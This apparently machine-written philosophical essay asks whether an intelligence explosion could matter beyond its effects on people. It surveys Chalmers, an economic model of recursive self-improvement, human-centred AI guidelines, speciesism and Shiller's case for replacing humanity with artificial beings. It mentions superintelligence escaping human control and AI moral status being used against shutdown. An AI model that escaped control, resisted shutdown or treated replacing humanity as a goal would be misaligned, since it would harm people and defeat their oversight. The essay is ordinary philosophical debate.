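# Should AI ethics value large-scale processes beyond their effects on people?

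## What does it mean to value an intelligence explosion beyond its effects on people?

Most work in AI ethics judges an AI system by what it does to human beings, such as whether it injures them, treats them unfairly, takes their jobs or cures their diseases. The principles that governments and international bodies have adopted mostly rest on the same standard. A smaller group of writers thinks that large-scale processes, meaning long developments involving many beings or systems, can also have value beyond the good and harm they do to individuals. This supposed additional value can be called "process value". Biological evolution and the history of a civilisation are examples of large-scale processes. Another is an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

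Process value is easily confused with more familiar ideas. Someone who says that advanced AI matters "beyond its effects on people" may be thinking of chickens, machines that can suffer, or mathematics, none of which has much to do with process value. Distinguishing these ideas requires a few terms from moral philosophy and a fairly exact account of what an intelligence explosion would be.

### Some terms from moral philosophy

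Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. A dental filling has instrumental value, while most people would say the freedom from toothache it brings has final value. Many philosophers write "intrinsic" instead of "final". *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of how things other than humans might matter, uses "intrinsic" in this sense and allows that what has intrinsic value can be abstract, such as happiness or diversity, so in principle it could be a process.

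A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient, even though she has no duties to anyone. A bicycle is not, so a vandal who smashes it wrongs at most its owner. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, so a woman whose migraines stop gains welfare even if nobody else notices. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare is pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or something else.

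Welfarism is the view that only the welfare of individuals has final value. A welfarist thinks that a beautiful cave painting adds nothing to the world if nobody will ever see it. Welfarists disagree about whose welfare to count and how to combine it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare it contains. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a happy life. A person-affecting theorist says they have made nothing worse, because their decision is worse for no one. A defender of the total view says the world is to that extent worse, because it contains less welfare than it might have. The same reasoning can seem to favour replacing humanity with a larger or happier population of some other kind. Narrow versions of the person-affecting view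 count only people who already exist. Someone who held a narrow version would ignore a nuclear waste leak that harmed only people born centuries later.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. His interest in it was openly instrumental. He began by claiming that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine early,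 and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's few sentences into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation to build such systems, or deliberate efforts to stop them.

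The explosion is the move from AI+ to AI++, or superintelligence. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, and let δ be the margin by which it exceeds its creator in intelligence. Suppose that any system that exceeds its creator by at least δ can create a system that exceeds it by at least δ. Then AI₁ can create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on, and the series reaches AI++ if enough steps of δ add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. The argument depends on this supposition, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

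Chalmers lists ways the thesis could be false. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation might yield only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to about 21% in total, so the machines would keep improving themselves forever without an explosion.

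Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the time it takes to design still faster ones. In principle, either could happen without the other. He quotes a version of the speed explosion from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine speed doubles after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on, with the intervals summing to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop both explosions before speed or intelligence became infinite, but he sees no reason to think that human minds are anywhere near those limits.

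Economists have since put the proportionality thesis into a form that measurements could in principle settle. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model two feedback loops in AI research. Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps those systems find further improvements. The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. Elasticities multiply along a loop, and the results for the separate loops add. If the total exceeds 1, progress speeds up even though nobody supplies more human researchers or more computing power; Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1 there is steady exponential growth, and below 1 growth tails off. Machines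 could take over the whole of AI research and the total might still lie below 1, which is why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. (Cunningham and colleagues themselves reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The looser sense, which Good and Chalmers had in mind, comes closer to their self-sustaining acceleration.)

As of September 2026, the best available guess is that the total is below 1 and rising. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and they take the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency to be about 6.5. Acceleration would then sustain itself if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5).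 To estimate the actual gain per point, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% per point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. As evidence in the other direction, they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The start of such an acceleration might not be obvious. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before any speed-up is visible, and progress can be fast without self-amplifying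 feedback.

### Five answers to the question of what counts

Chalmers remarks that to decide whether it would be good for the total to pass 1, one has to think about the relationship between intelligence and value. People who do so start from very different ideas of what has final value. Five of these ideas matter here, and each includes everything in the previous one and adds something.

1. **People alive now.** An intelligence explosion is good if it cures their illnesses and bad if it kills them. Those who hold a narrow person-affecting view stop here.
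2. **Future people too.** If the explosion ended the human race, the loss would include all the lives that people would otherwise have gone on to live.
3. **All sentient beings,** meaning all that can feel pleasure or pain. That brings in animals, and also digital minds, if AI systems ever have experiences of their own. Should the research behind the explosion be the work of a billion AI systems that suffer while they do it, their suffering counts directly.
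4. **Goods that need benefit no one,** such as knowledge or beauty. A proof that no one ever reads, and that no one is any happier for, might still make the world a little better.
5. **Large-scale processes as such.** The explosion itself counts, whatever it does to anyone and whatever it produces.

Most arguments for or against an intelligence explosion appeal only to its effects on living and future people. Chalmers hopes for an end to disease and poverty and fears the end of the human race. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly lists gains in science and healthcare, along with the danger that humans lose control of systems able to build their own successors. Someone could accept all of these points and still think the explosion has no final value.

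The phrase "beyond its effects on people" is ambiguous. It could refer to sentient beings that are not people, to goods that benefit no one, or to processes, and only the claim about processes is in dispute here. An advocate for digital minds can still be a strict welfarist, because she disagrees with human-centred ethics only about which beings matter morally. Someone who thinks that an unread proof has value rejects welfarism, but still has no reason to value an intelligence explosion except as a way of getting proofs, which would be just as valuable if a human mathematician found them.

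Because some people doubt that there is a single thing called intelligence, Chalmers restates his argument for an intelligence explosion in terms of two capacities. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, because systems with more of it can build systems with even more. Programming ability might be an example. H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or to be happy, and it rises along with G if the two are suitably correlated. Chalmers says that, in practice, people care about an intelligence explosion because they care about explosions in capacities like H. A believer in process value, however, says that the runaway growth of G would matter even if no H came with it.

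Few people explicitly say that an intelligence explosion has value beyond its effects on people. Owe and colleagues group the nonhuman things that philosophers have thought intrinsically valuable into life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity, aesthetic quality and "everything". They have no category for processes. Species and ecosystems are probably the closest, since they are also wholes made up of many members, and anyone who values everything would have to value intelligence explosions too. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, who treats designed intelligence as a stage in the history of the universe, seems to value something like an intelligence explosion for more than its effects on people.

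One can also give an intelligence explosion weight without claiming that its value is independent of what people think. Owe and colleagues distinguish object-based moral theories, on which a thing has intrinsic value regardless of how many people value it, from subject-based ones, which start from the views of some population and try to satisfy them. A democracy is roughly subject-based. If one citizen values ecosystems for their own sake and another values handkerchiefs, both ecosystems and handkerchiefs get some weight. So if enough voters valued an intelligence explosion, their government would have some reason to favor one, and would lose that reason if they changed their minds. A believer in process value makes the object-based claim, and so thinks the voters could be wrong.

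Someone can consistently extend moral concern from people to animals, and then to digital minds, without accepting the rest of the five answers. The case for including animals rests on the capacity to suffer, which they share with humans. Jeremy Bentham's question, which Owe and colleagues quote, was "Can they suffer?" An intelligence explosion cannot suffer. It has no point of view from which things go well or badly, even if the machines taking part in it do. A believer in process value may fairly reply that she never appealed to suffering, but then she needs a separate argument, because the one for including animals does not support her view.

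### Two futures with the same welfare

An actual intelligence explosion would greatly affect people, so it is hard to tell whether someone who welcomes one values the process itself or its benefits, such as cures for cancer. A thought experiment can separate these motives by holding the effects on people constant.

Two possible futures contain exactly the same individuals, human and nonhuman, and each individual's life goes equally well in both. Both futures also contain a sealed computing centre full of machines that have no feelings. In the explosion future, each generation of these machines designs a more capable successor, at a quickening pace, and after some years the machines far surpass every human mind. Then the hardware wears out. None of their discoveries ever leave the building, and nobody outside learns what happened there. In the flat future, the same machines use the same amount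 of electricity to repeat the same calculations until they wear out.

Every kind of welfarist has to call these futures equally good. Both contain the same individuals, so person-affecting theorists and defenders of the total view, who disagree about the value of creating new people, must agree here. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes no difference, because each of them fares just as badly in both. Caring about rights as well as welfare makes no difference either, because nobody violates any rights in either future. Someone who believes in process value can consider one future better than the other. She will probably prefer the explosion future, although she could think it worse, since a process might have negative final value.

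The case works only if welfare is equal in both futures. Either the machines must lack feelings, or the same machines with the same feelings must also exist in the flat future. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use "intelligence" to mean the power to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments, and they say that a machine with enormous power of this kind need not be sentient.

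Desires are a subtler problem. Some philosophers think a person's life goes better whenever something she wants happens, even if she never finds out. If they are right, someone who wants an intelligence explosion is better off in the future where one happens, even if she dies without hearing of it, and a welfarist could prefer that future for her sake. The simplest remedy is to stipulate that nobody in either future has any desire about whether an explosion happens.

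Knowledge raises a different difficulty, because it makes a preference for the explosion future harder to interpret even though it doesn't change anyone's welfare. The machines in the desert presumably discovered a good deal before they wore out, so someone who values unread proofs can prefer that future without having any opinion about processes. We can separate the two by changing the flat future so that it ends with the same discoveries and the same final machines, but human engineers design every generation over several centuries, again with no difference to anyone's welfare. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. The revised flat future also reaches superintelligence, but slowly and through human design. Anyone who still prefers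 the explosion future must think something about the route matters, perhaps its speed or the fact that the machines managed it by themselves. It is not obvious which of these should matter, or why either would make a world better.

Even with all this fixed, first reactions deserve some caution. Muehlhauser and Helm point to psychological research in which people overwhelmingly associate intelligence with good traits. A reader who likes the explosion future may be picturing minds that grow wiser and kinder with each generation. But Muehlhauser and Helm's own example of a machine with great power to achieve its goals is one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It need not be honest, modest or responsive to moral argument. The reader can instead imagine machines that get better, at a quickening rate, at working out how to make paperclips. If the explosion future then loses its appeal,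 the appeal probably came from the imagined wisdom.

Some people will prefer a future with an intelligence explosion even if everyone would fare equally well without one. This preference commits them to little, because it leaves open how much the process matters. One person might think it matters just enough to break a tie between such futures, while another might think it could outweigh a great many human lives.

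## Why do human-centred frameworks stop at people?

AI guidelines rarely address whether an intelligence explosion matters for its own sake. Most consider only AI's effects on people, and few explain why. However, some of the best-known texts are less strictly limited to people than their "human-centred" labels suggest.

### What the main texts commit their authors to

The purpose of the EU's AI Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection" (Article 1, European Commission text). The Act therefore protects the environment as one of the things the EU guarantees to people. As Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) point out in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the Act does not mention animals, but the voluntary code of practice that experts wrote to accompany it in 2025 does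 include risks to "non-human welfare" among those that companies should look for.

In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called for AI that benefits "people and the planet". It seems to have included the planet for instrumental reasons, since it said developers should protect natural environments, reduce inequality and so on, "thus invigorating inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". The 2019 text also had a principle headed "Human-centred values and fairness". Governments have since adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the OECD website now heads that principle "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy", which is if anything more plainly about people.

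UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* went further. According to Coghlan and colleagues, one of its four core values is "environment and ecosystem flourishing", and its preamble mentions animal welfare. UNESCO's explanation is that humanity "and other living beings" need ecosystems to enjoy the benefits of advances in AI. This still treats ecosystems as a means, though for other living beings as well as people.

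*Antiqua et nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, bases human dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his image, and it judges new technologies by whether they respect that dignity. Microsoft AI gives people a similar priority without relying on theology. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, introduced the phrase "humanist superintelligence" in 2025 for extremely capable AI that always works in the service of people.

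A framework can leave out nonhumans without claiming that only people matter. In a research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), the environmental ethicist Andrea Owe counts both the omission and the claim as failures to give nonhumans moral consideration, but only the claim denies that they matter. In the passages above, the OECD, the EU's lawmakers and Microsoft don't say whether anything other than people has final value. A 2019 EU text, quoted in Guest's *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), comes closest to a denial when it gives the human being "a unique and inalienable moral status". But a unique status doesn't rule out the moral importance of others, just as a ship's captain has a unique status on board and the passengers still matter. The Vatican's claim about dignity is likewise compatible with other animals having value.

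The label "human-centred" explains little by itself. Guest finds four themes under "human-centred AI": supporting people's skills without displacing them or violating their rights, building in values such as transparency, using human performance as a benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology. None of these is a claim about what is valuable for its own sake. A researcher who gives a language model a memory test designed for undergraduates is doing human-centred AI in the last sense, but she could also value whales for their own sake. Guest thinks AI is unavoidably human-centred because it always involves machines appearing to do some human mental work. On her definition, even a pocket calculator can count as AI, and what matters is whether it saves an adult time or keeps a child from learning to add.

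Other writers use the language of human flourishing for aims that extend beyond humans. *Positive Alignment: Artificial Intelligence for Human Flourishing* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, defines its goal as AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing".

### How common the silence is

The fullest count comes from *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute study by Owe and Seth Baum. They examined a collection of AI ethics principles compiled by other researchers, a list of projects aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can), and two academic books. They looked for any attention to animals, the natural environment or AI systems themselves.

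| What Owe and Baum examined | Total | No attention to nonhumans |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 |
| Projects aiming at artificial general intelligence | 45 | 40 |
| Chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 |
| Chapters in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 |

About nine in ten sets of principles ignored nonhumans altogether. In the two books, the only nonhumans to get sustained attention were AI systems. One might expect writers on sustainability to do better, but Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, report that only 10 of 82 publications on AI and sustainability treat nonhumans as mattering for their own sake. (The same paper gives a different count for book chapters, 8 of 34 with some attention to nonhumans, and does not explain the difference.)

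These counts are some years old, and guidelines have multiplied since, but Coghlan and colleagues still find that only a tiny number consider animals. The figures don't show why. Perhaps the drafters thought about pigs and decided that they don't matter, but more probably they were thinking about problems like facial recognition or unfair lending and didn't consider pigs at all.

### Reasons for stopping at people

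Drafters of human-centred frameworks could argue that human beings are the only moral patients we can be sure AI will harm. A man who loses his disability benefit because of a faulty algorithm has been harmed, but nobody knows whether a chatbot can be. This argument has some force against including digital minds. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists have no agreed way to identify consciousness even in biological systems. They add that if AI is wrongly treated as conscious, operators might hesitate to shut down a malfunctioning system in an emergency, and companies might shift the blame for fatal accidents onto their products. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 items and found widespread agreement that some artificial entities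 could warrant moral consideration in future, but one can accept this and still have considerable doubt about any particular system.

The argument fails for animals, because few people doubt that a hen can suffer, and AI plainly affects hens. Coghlan and colleagues mention software that manages conditions on intensive farms and automated systems that find and kill pests. They also expect AI to improve veterinary care and replace some animal experiments. *Seen but overlooked*, a 2026 article on animals in AI ethics, cites many countries' animal welfare laws as evidence that people already think animal interests count to some extent.

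Appealing to certainty works differently when the subject is process value. Someone who doubts that a chatbot feels pain is unsure about a fact, even if that fact is hard to discover. But two people could agree on every fact about the sealed machines in the explosion future and still disagree about whether the explosion was worth anything, so more evidence about the machines would not settle the question.

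A second reason for stopping at people is that developers and states answer to people, such as customers, voters and courts. Coghlan and colleagues observe that the human-centred label usefully reminds people that technology should serve society and not just the technology's owners, and Baum and Owe praise it on the same grounds. But officials need not protect only the interests of the people they answer to. A child's guardian, for example, answers to a court but protects the child's interests. Voters can also tell their government to care about something other than voters, as they do when they support a law against cruelty to animals. Accountability does give officials and companies a reason not to pursue a cosmic goal that the public has never accepted, even if the goal is a good one.

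Human-centred frameworks may also stop at people because agreement seems possible about human interests but never about cosmic ones. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, propose five values that they think are already widely agreed on: survival, continued existence across generations, society, education and truth. They sort all 17 of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals under the first four. No goal is explicitly about truth, though they think every goal depends on it. They also argue that valuing human extinction is absurd because it amounts to valuing not valuing, since extinction would leave no humans to value anything.

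At most, this shows that people who care about anything have a reason to keep humanity going, not that only humans matter. It also assumes that nothing else, whether an ape or some future machine, could value anything once humans were gone.

Agreement also extends beyond human interests. Two of the UN goals are to protect life below water and life on land, although Hou and Green classify both as ways of securing the human future. The Université de Montréal held citizen deliberations on AI before producing its 2017 declaration. Coghlan and colleagues report that the declaration's first principle is that AI must permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings". One such exercise proves little about the rest of the world, but it suggests that members of the public can consider other species when asked. People also agree less about human interests than a list of five values implies.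 Hou and Green themselves say that "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" in an AI system are hard to define.

Very few people explicitly accept process value, far fewer than accept that animal welfare matters. That is a decent reason for a government not to base its AI policy on process value, but philosophers could be right about something that hardly anyone believes.

### The charge of speciesism

Baum and Owe think that stopping at people is a mistake, even if it looks practical. They argue that humans are part of nature, not supernatural, and that other species can also form preferences, feel pleasure and pain, and have lives worth living. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Owe concludes that valuing something for its own sake in humans but not in nonhumans is arguably an unfair bias.

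The usual name for such a bias is speciesism, a word that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. Singer compared it to racism. A speciesist gives less weight to a pig's pain because the pig is not human, just as a racist gives less weight to a man's pain because of his race, though neither difference makes the pain hurt any less.

The argument is strong because it requires consistency. Anyone who says that a human's pain is bad because of how it feels has to explain why a pig's pain isn't bad too, if it feels much the same. The appeal to nature adds little to this argument, since gravel is also part of nature, and an alien who could feel pain would matter even if she shared no ancestors with anything on Earth.

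This demand applies most easily to beings that feel. Baum and Owe also mention theories that value all living things, ecosystems or even lifeless environments for their own sake, and they describe these theories as open to debate. A forest does not feel pain, so valuing it for its own sake requires a different argument. Owe thinks compelling arguments can be made for biodiversity, for instance. Like a forest, an intelligence explosion has no interests to discount, so ignoring it cannot be speciesism in Singer's sense.

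Baum and Owe suggest that the main aim of AI should be to make things go better for every sentient creature and for nature, now and in later generations. This principle would cover hens and wetlands but give no weight to the sealed machines. They also want computer scientists to find ways to represent nonhuman interests, because systems that learn what to value by watching human behaviour may not learn what is good for a hen.

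Leaving out nonhumans matters more when AI has more power. Human-centred rules for a hospital's appointment-booking system are unlikely to harm animals. But Baum and Owe warn that if humans lost control of a superintelligence, the value of the outcome could depend heavily on whether its designers had taken nonhumans into account. They argue that neglecting nonhumans could then lose an "astronomical" amount of value.

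### Favouring one's own kind

The best-known reply to the charge of speciesism is "The Human Prejudice", an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 2006, after his death. Williams denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be more important than other animals. Things matter to someone, and when humans ask what matters, they have to ask as humans. So a woman who pulls a stranger out of a river because he is a fellow human has a good reason, and she does not need a theory of what makes humans superior to other animals. She can care about other animals too, since humans are capable of that concern.

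Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to Earth, study its history, and conclude that things will not improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Some humans might find this reasoning persuasive and offer to help. Williams thought we should ask them which side they were on. Similarly, if someone argued that humanity should make way for an intelligence explosion because the universe would be richer, Williams would ask why a human being should take the universe's side.

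Zhou and colleagues build a similar loyalty into an AI framework they call "human-centralism", in which human interests come first when they conflict with those of possibly conscious AI systems. They argue that humanity may put humans first, just as people put their own families first. They reply that the charge of speciesism requires a "view from nowhere", a standpoint outside every human perspective, which nobody can occupy. In their view, human priority is the default, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to treat AI as morally equal.

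In practice, the priority that Zhou and colleagues give to humans looks more like a fixed commitment than a presumption that evidence could overturn. They say that their framework should evolve, but they never say what evidence would be enough to end human priority. They do set a standard for overturning their second default, that AI systems are not conscious. It would take broad agreement among the relevant scientists, together with a formal legal process. Even if an AI system turned out to be conscious, they would keep human interests as "the primary concern". The system would not automatically get even the rights of an animal, and by default people would be allowed to shut it down.

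The comparison with families also fails to justify leaving nonhumans out, though it can justify giving humans priority, perhaps a great deal of it. A father may feed his own daughter before the neighbours' children, but he may not poison their well to water her garden, and their hunger should still matter to him. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit, at least in principle, since they allow that other conscious beings may have moral status. Owe and Baum set aside the question of how much nonhumans should count compared with humans. The two papers' claims are therefore compatible, and the real dispute is about how much harm to something else a given human benefit can justify.

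Singer can make the charge of speciesism without taking a standpoint outside all human perspectives. He can start from what most people already believe, that pain is bad because of how it feels, and ask them to apply it consistently. Williams would answer that being human is a reason in its own right. But any group could claim the loyalty that Williams defends. Aliens could favour their own kind on the same grounds, and nothing in his argument would persuade them to spare us.

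Williams's reply is a stronger objection to process value than to the case for animals. A pig has a point of view, so things can go badly for it whether or not the universe has one too. An explosion among unfeeling machines has no point of view, so if the universe has none either and no one values the explosion, it is hard to see from what point of view it would be valuable. A believer in process value could answer that something can be valuable without being valuable from any point of view, but she needs an argument for that. Alternatively, she could say that people may come to care about such processes, as many already care about ancient forests. That would be consistent with Williams's view, but it gives up the claim that people who don't care are making a mistake.

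Someone who merely puts humans first can accept process value. In the two futures with equal welfare, no human gains or loses anything, so she can prefer the explosion future and still put humans first. She would object only if people were asked to sacrifice something for it.

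## How far does concern for individuals reach beyond people alive today?

Someone who thinks that only individuals matter can say a good deal about an intelligence explosion, even if she counts just the eight billion people alive today. Most people also want to count those who will live later, which is difficult because what we do now affects who those people will be.

### Policies that change who will exist

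Suppose a government can either let companies automate the economy as fast as they like or make them go slowly. Under the fast policy, people will be slightly richer for the next two centuries. After that, farms and power stations will depend on old automated systems that nobody knows how to repair, and people will often be hungry and ill, though their lives will still be worth living. Under the slow policy, people living after those two centuries will be much better off. The fast policy seems wrong because it does great damage later for a small gain now.

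Yet it is hard to name anyone the fast policy harms. Automation changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A clerk who loses her job in Leeds may move to Bristol and marry a man she would otherwise never have met. Even a couple who would have married anyway will probably conceive at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm, and so have a different child. Over two centuries these differences spread until probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. A hungry man in 2250 who is glad to be alive therefore can't complain that the slow policy would have made him better off, because under that policy he would never have existed.

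This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. In his example, a community uses up its natural resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which the quality of life falls sharply. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the difficulty to the idea, as Parfit described it, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that is right and the fast policy is bad for no one, then it isn't bad. Counting future people doesn't help, because the hungry man has no complaint even when he is counted.

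A person-affecting theorist can accept that the fast policy isn't wrong, though few people will believe that. She can blame the officials for their carelessness, though that criticism is more about them than about the hunger. Or she can argue that a choice may wrong someone without leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

The last response is especially attractive for digital minds, because their makers choose so much about them. A company might build a million conscious research assistants whose lives are anxious and dull, but just worth living. A calmer design would have produced different minds, so the company could tell each assistant that it has nothing to complain about, since it wouldn't otherwise exist. A father can't excuse neglecting his daughter that way, and Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) reject this sort of excuse in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*.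 They argue that some possible AIs would differ from human beings in no morally relevant way, and that we would owe such AIs no less because we had created them. If anything, we would owe them more than we owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children.

### The total view and its price

A defender of the total view adds up the welfare under each policy, whoever has it. If the populations are about the same size, she finds that the fast policy produces less welfare, so she can call it worse without identifying anyone it harms.

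The total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units of welfare each, have a trillion units in total, while two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, have two trillion. A defender of the total view has to prefer the larger population, even if creating it meant reducing the original ten billion from 100 units each to one. Some philosophers reply that this conclusion isn't repugnant, or that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view is still Parfit's, that the conclusion is repugnant.

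With digital minds, the repugnant conclusion could become a practical choice. Software is easy to copy, and an operator with a fixed amount of computing power might really have to choose between a few minds with rich lives and a great many with meagre ones. Very large numbers also make very small chances important. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, imagine a planet covered with server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy AIs, while a modest number of humans work as janitors and maintenance staff. The expected number of happy AIs is a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. If each is at least as happy as a typical person now, a defender of the total view should prefer that planet to ours. (Nick Bostrom has used similar sums to estimate the cost of delaying the settlement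 of space.)

The same reasoning can favor insects over humans, even without AI. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10<sup>19</sup>. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they have the capacity of ten trillion people, over a thousand times that of humanity. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls the result the "rebugnant conclusion": if we had to choose between humans and ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should choose the ants. Sebo accepts this in principle, but he thinks it may be hard in practice to ensure that insects' lives contain more good than bad, since so many die young.

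Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that several common moral principles, combined with recent science, threaten the priority that humans usually give themselves. One is tempted to accept that humanity deserves less priority, while the other would rather revise the principles.

### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller defends a conclusion that many readers would treat as a reason to revise the principles. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial beings with better lives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

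1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with much better lives, and do so more efficiently.
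4. Humans could die out without great cost to themselves.
5. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even when our choice changes who those later people will be.

So, once such beings are possible, we should replace ourselves with them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he does not want to bar anyone from having children. He imagines people choosing artificial successors instead of children, or each human generation being much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

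Shiller's fifth premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, connects his argument to the non-identity problem. He starts with a principle that most people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Continuing to heat the planet for profit would be wrong even if the people who suffered from it owed their existence to our choice. One might accept this and still deny that we must make the future better, because harming is worse than failing to help. Shiller replies that this distinction makes little sense here, because if every choice produces different people, no particular person's welfare goes up or down. A rule against lowering future welfare can then only mean that we shouldn't choose the future with less welfare, which requires us to choose the one with more.

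He also points out that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future will do some harm and some good. If only the harms counted, we could adopt almost none of these policies, so we have to give some weight to benefits for future people.

This is a good argument for caring about benefits, but it doesn't show that replacing humanity would do little harm. Shiller thinks the last humans need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring. But many people want grandchildren, or are working on things they hope later people will continue. If a person's life goes worse whenever something she badly wants fails to happen, the end of humanity would harm many people, however comfortable they were. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias like attachment to one's own race. Even if he is right, frustrating that desire can harm the person who has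 it. He could answer that a lasting utopia would justify the harm, but then his argument would no longer depend on the harm being small.

*Why I am not a successionist* concedes more to Shiller but still opposes replacement. It grants that a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans" would be hard to justify, and that a utilitarian should accept replacement by an AI that really did maximise value. Its opposition rests on a preference for one's own kind, like preferring one's family to similar strangers. This is close to Bernard Williams's position and faces the same difficulty, since the machines could prefer their own kind too.

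Shiller also answers three objections to replacement. If some hardship makes a life better, we could give artificial beings the right amount, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. We could try to improve humans instead, but evolved bodies may be hard to repair, and they would still need a lot of food and space. Finally, if humans add to the world's diversity, artificial beings could be even more diverse, and we could keep a few human communities going.

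None of this requires process value. Shiller wants replacement because the successors would have better lives. His case would be just as strong if engineers designed those successors slowly, without an intelligence explosion, or if the successors were no cleverer than we are but much happier. The sealed machines in the explosion future, which feel nothing, would give him no reason to act. He allows that a world full of identical creatures would lack something valuable however well they lived. That value may go beyond welfare, but he mentions it in reply to the objection about diversity, and his main argument doesn't depend on it.

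### Minds that feel nothing, or feel worse

Shiller simply assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, though he grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that they were. A debate about a more cautious plan shows how much depends on this assumption.

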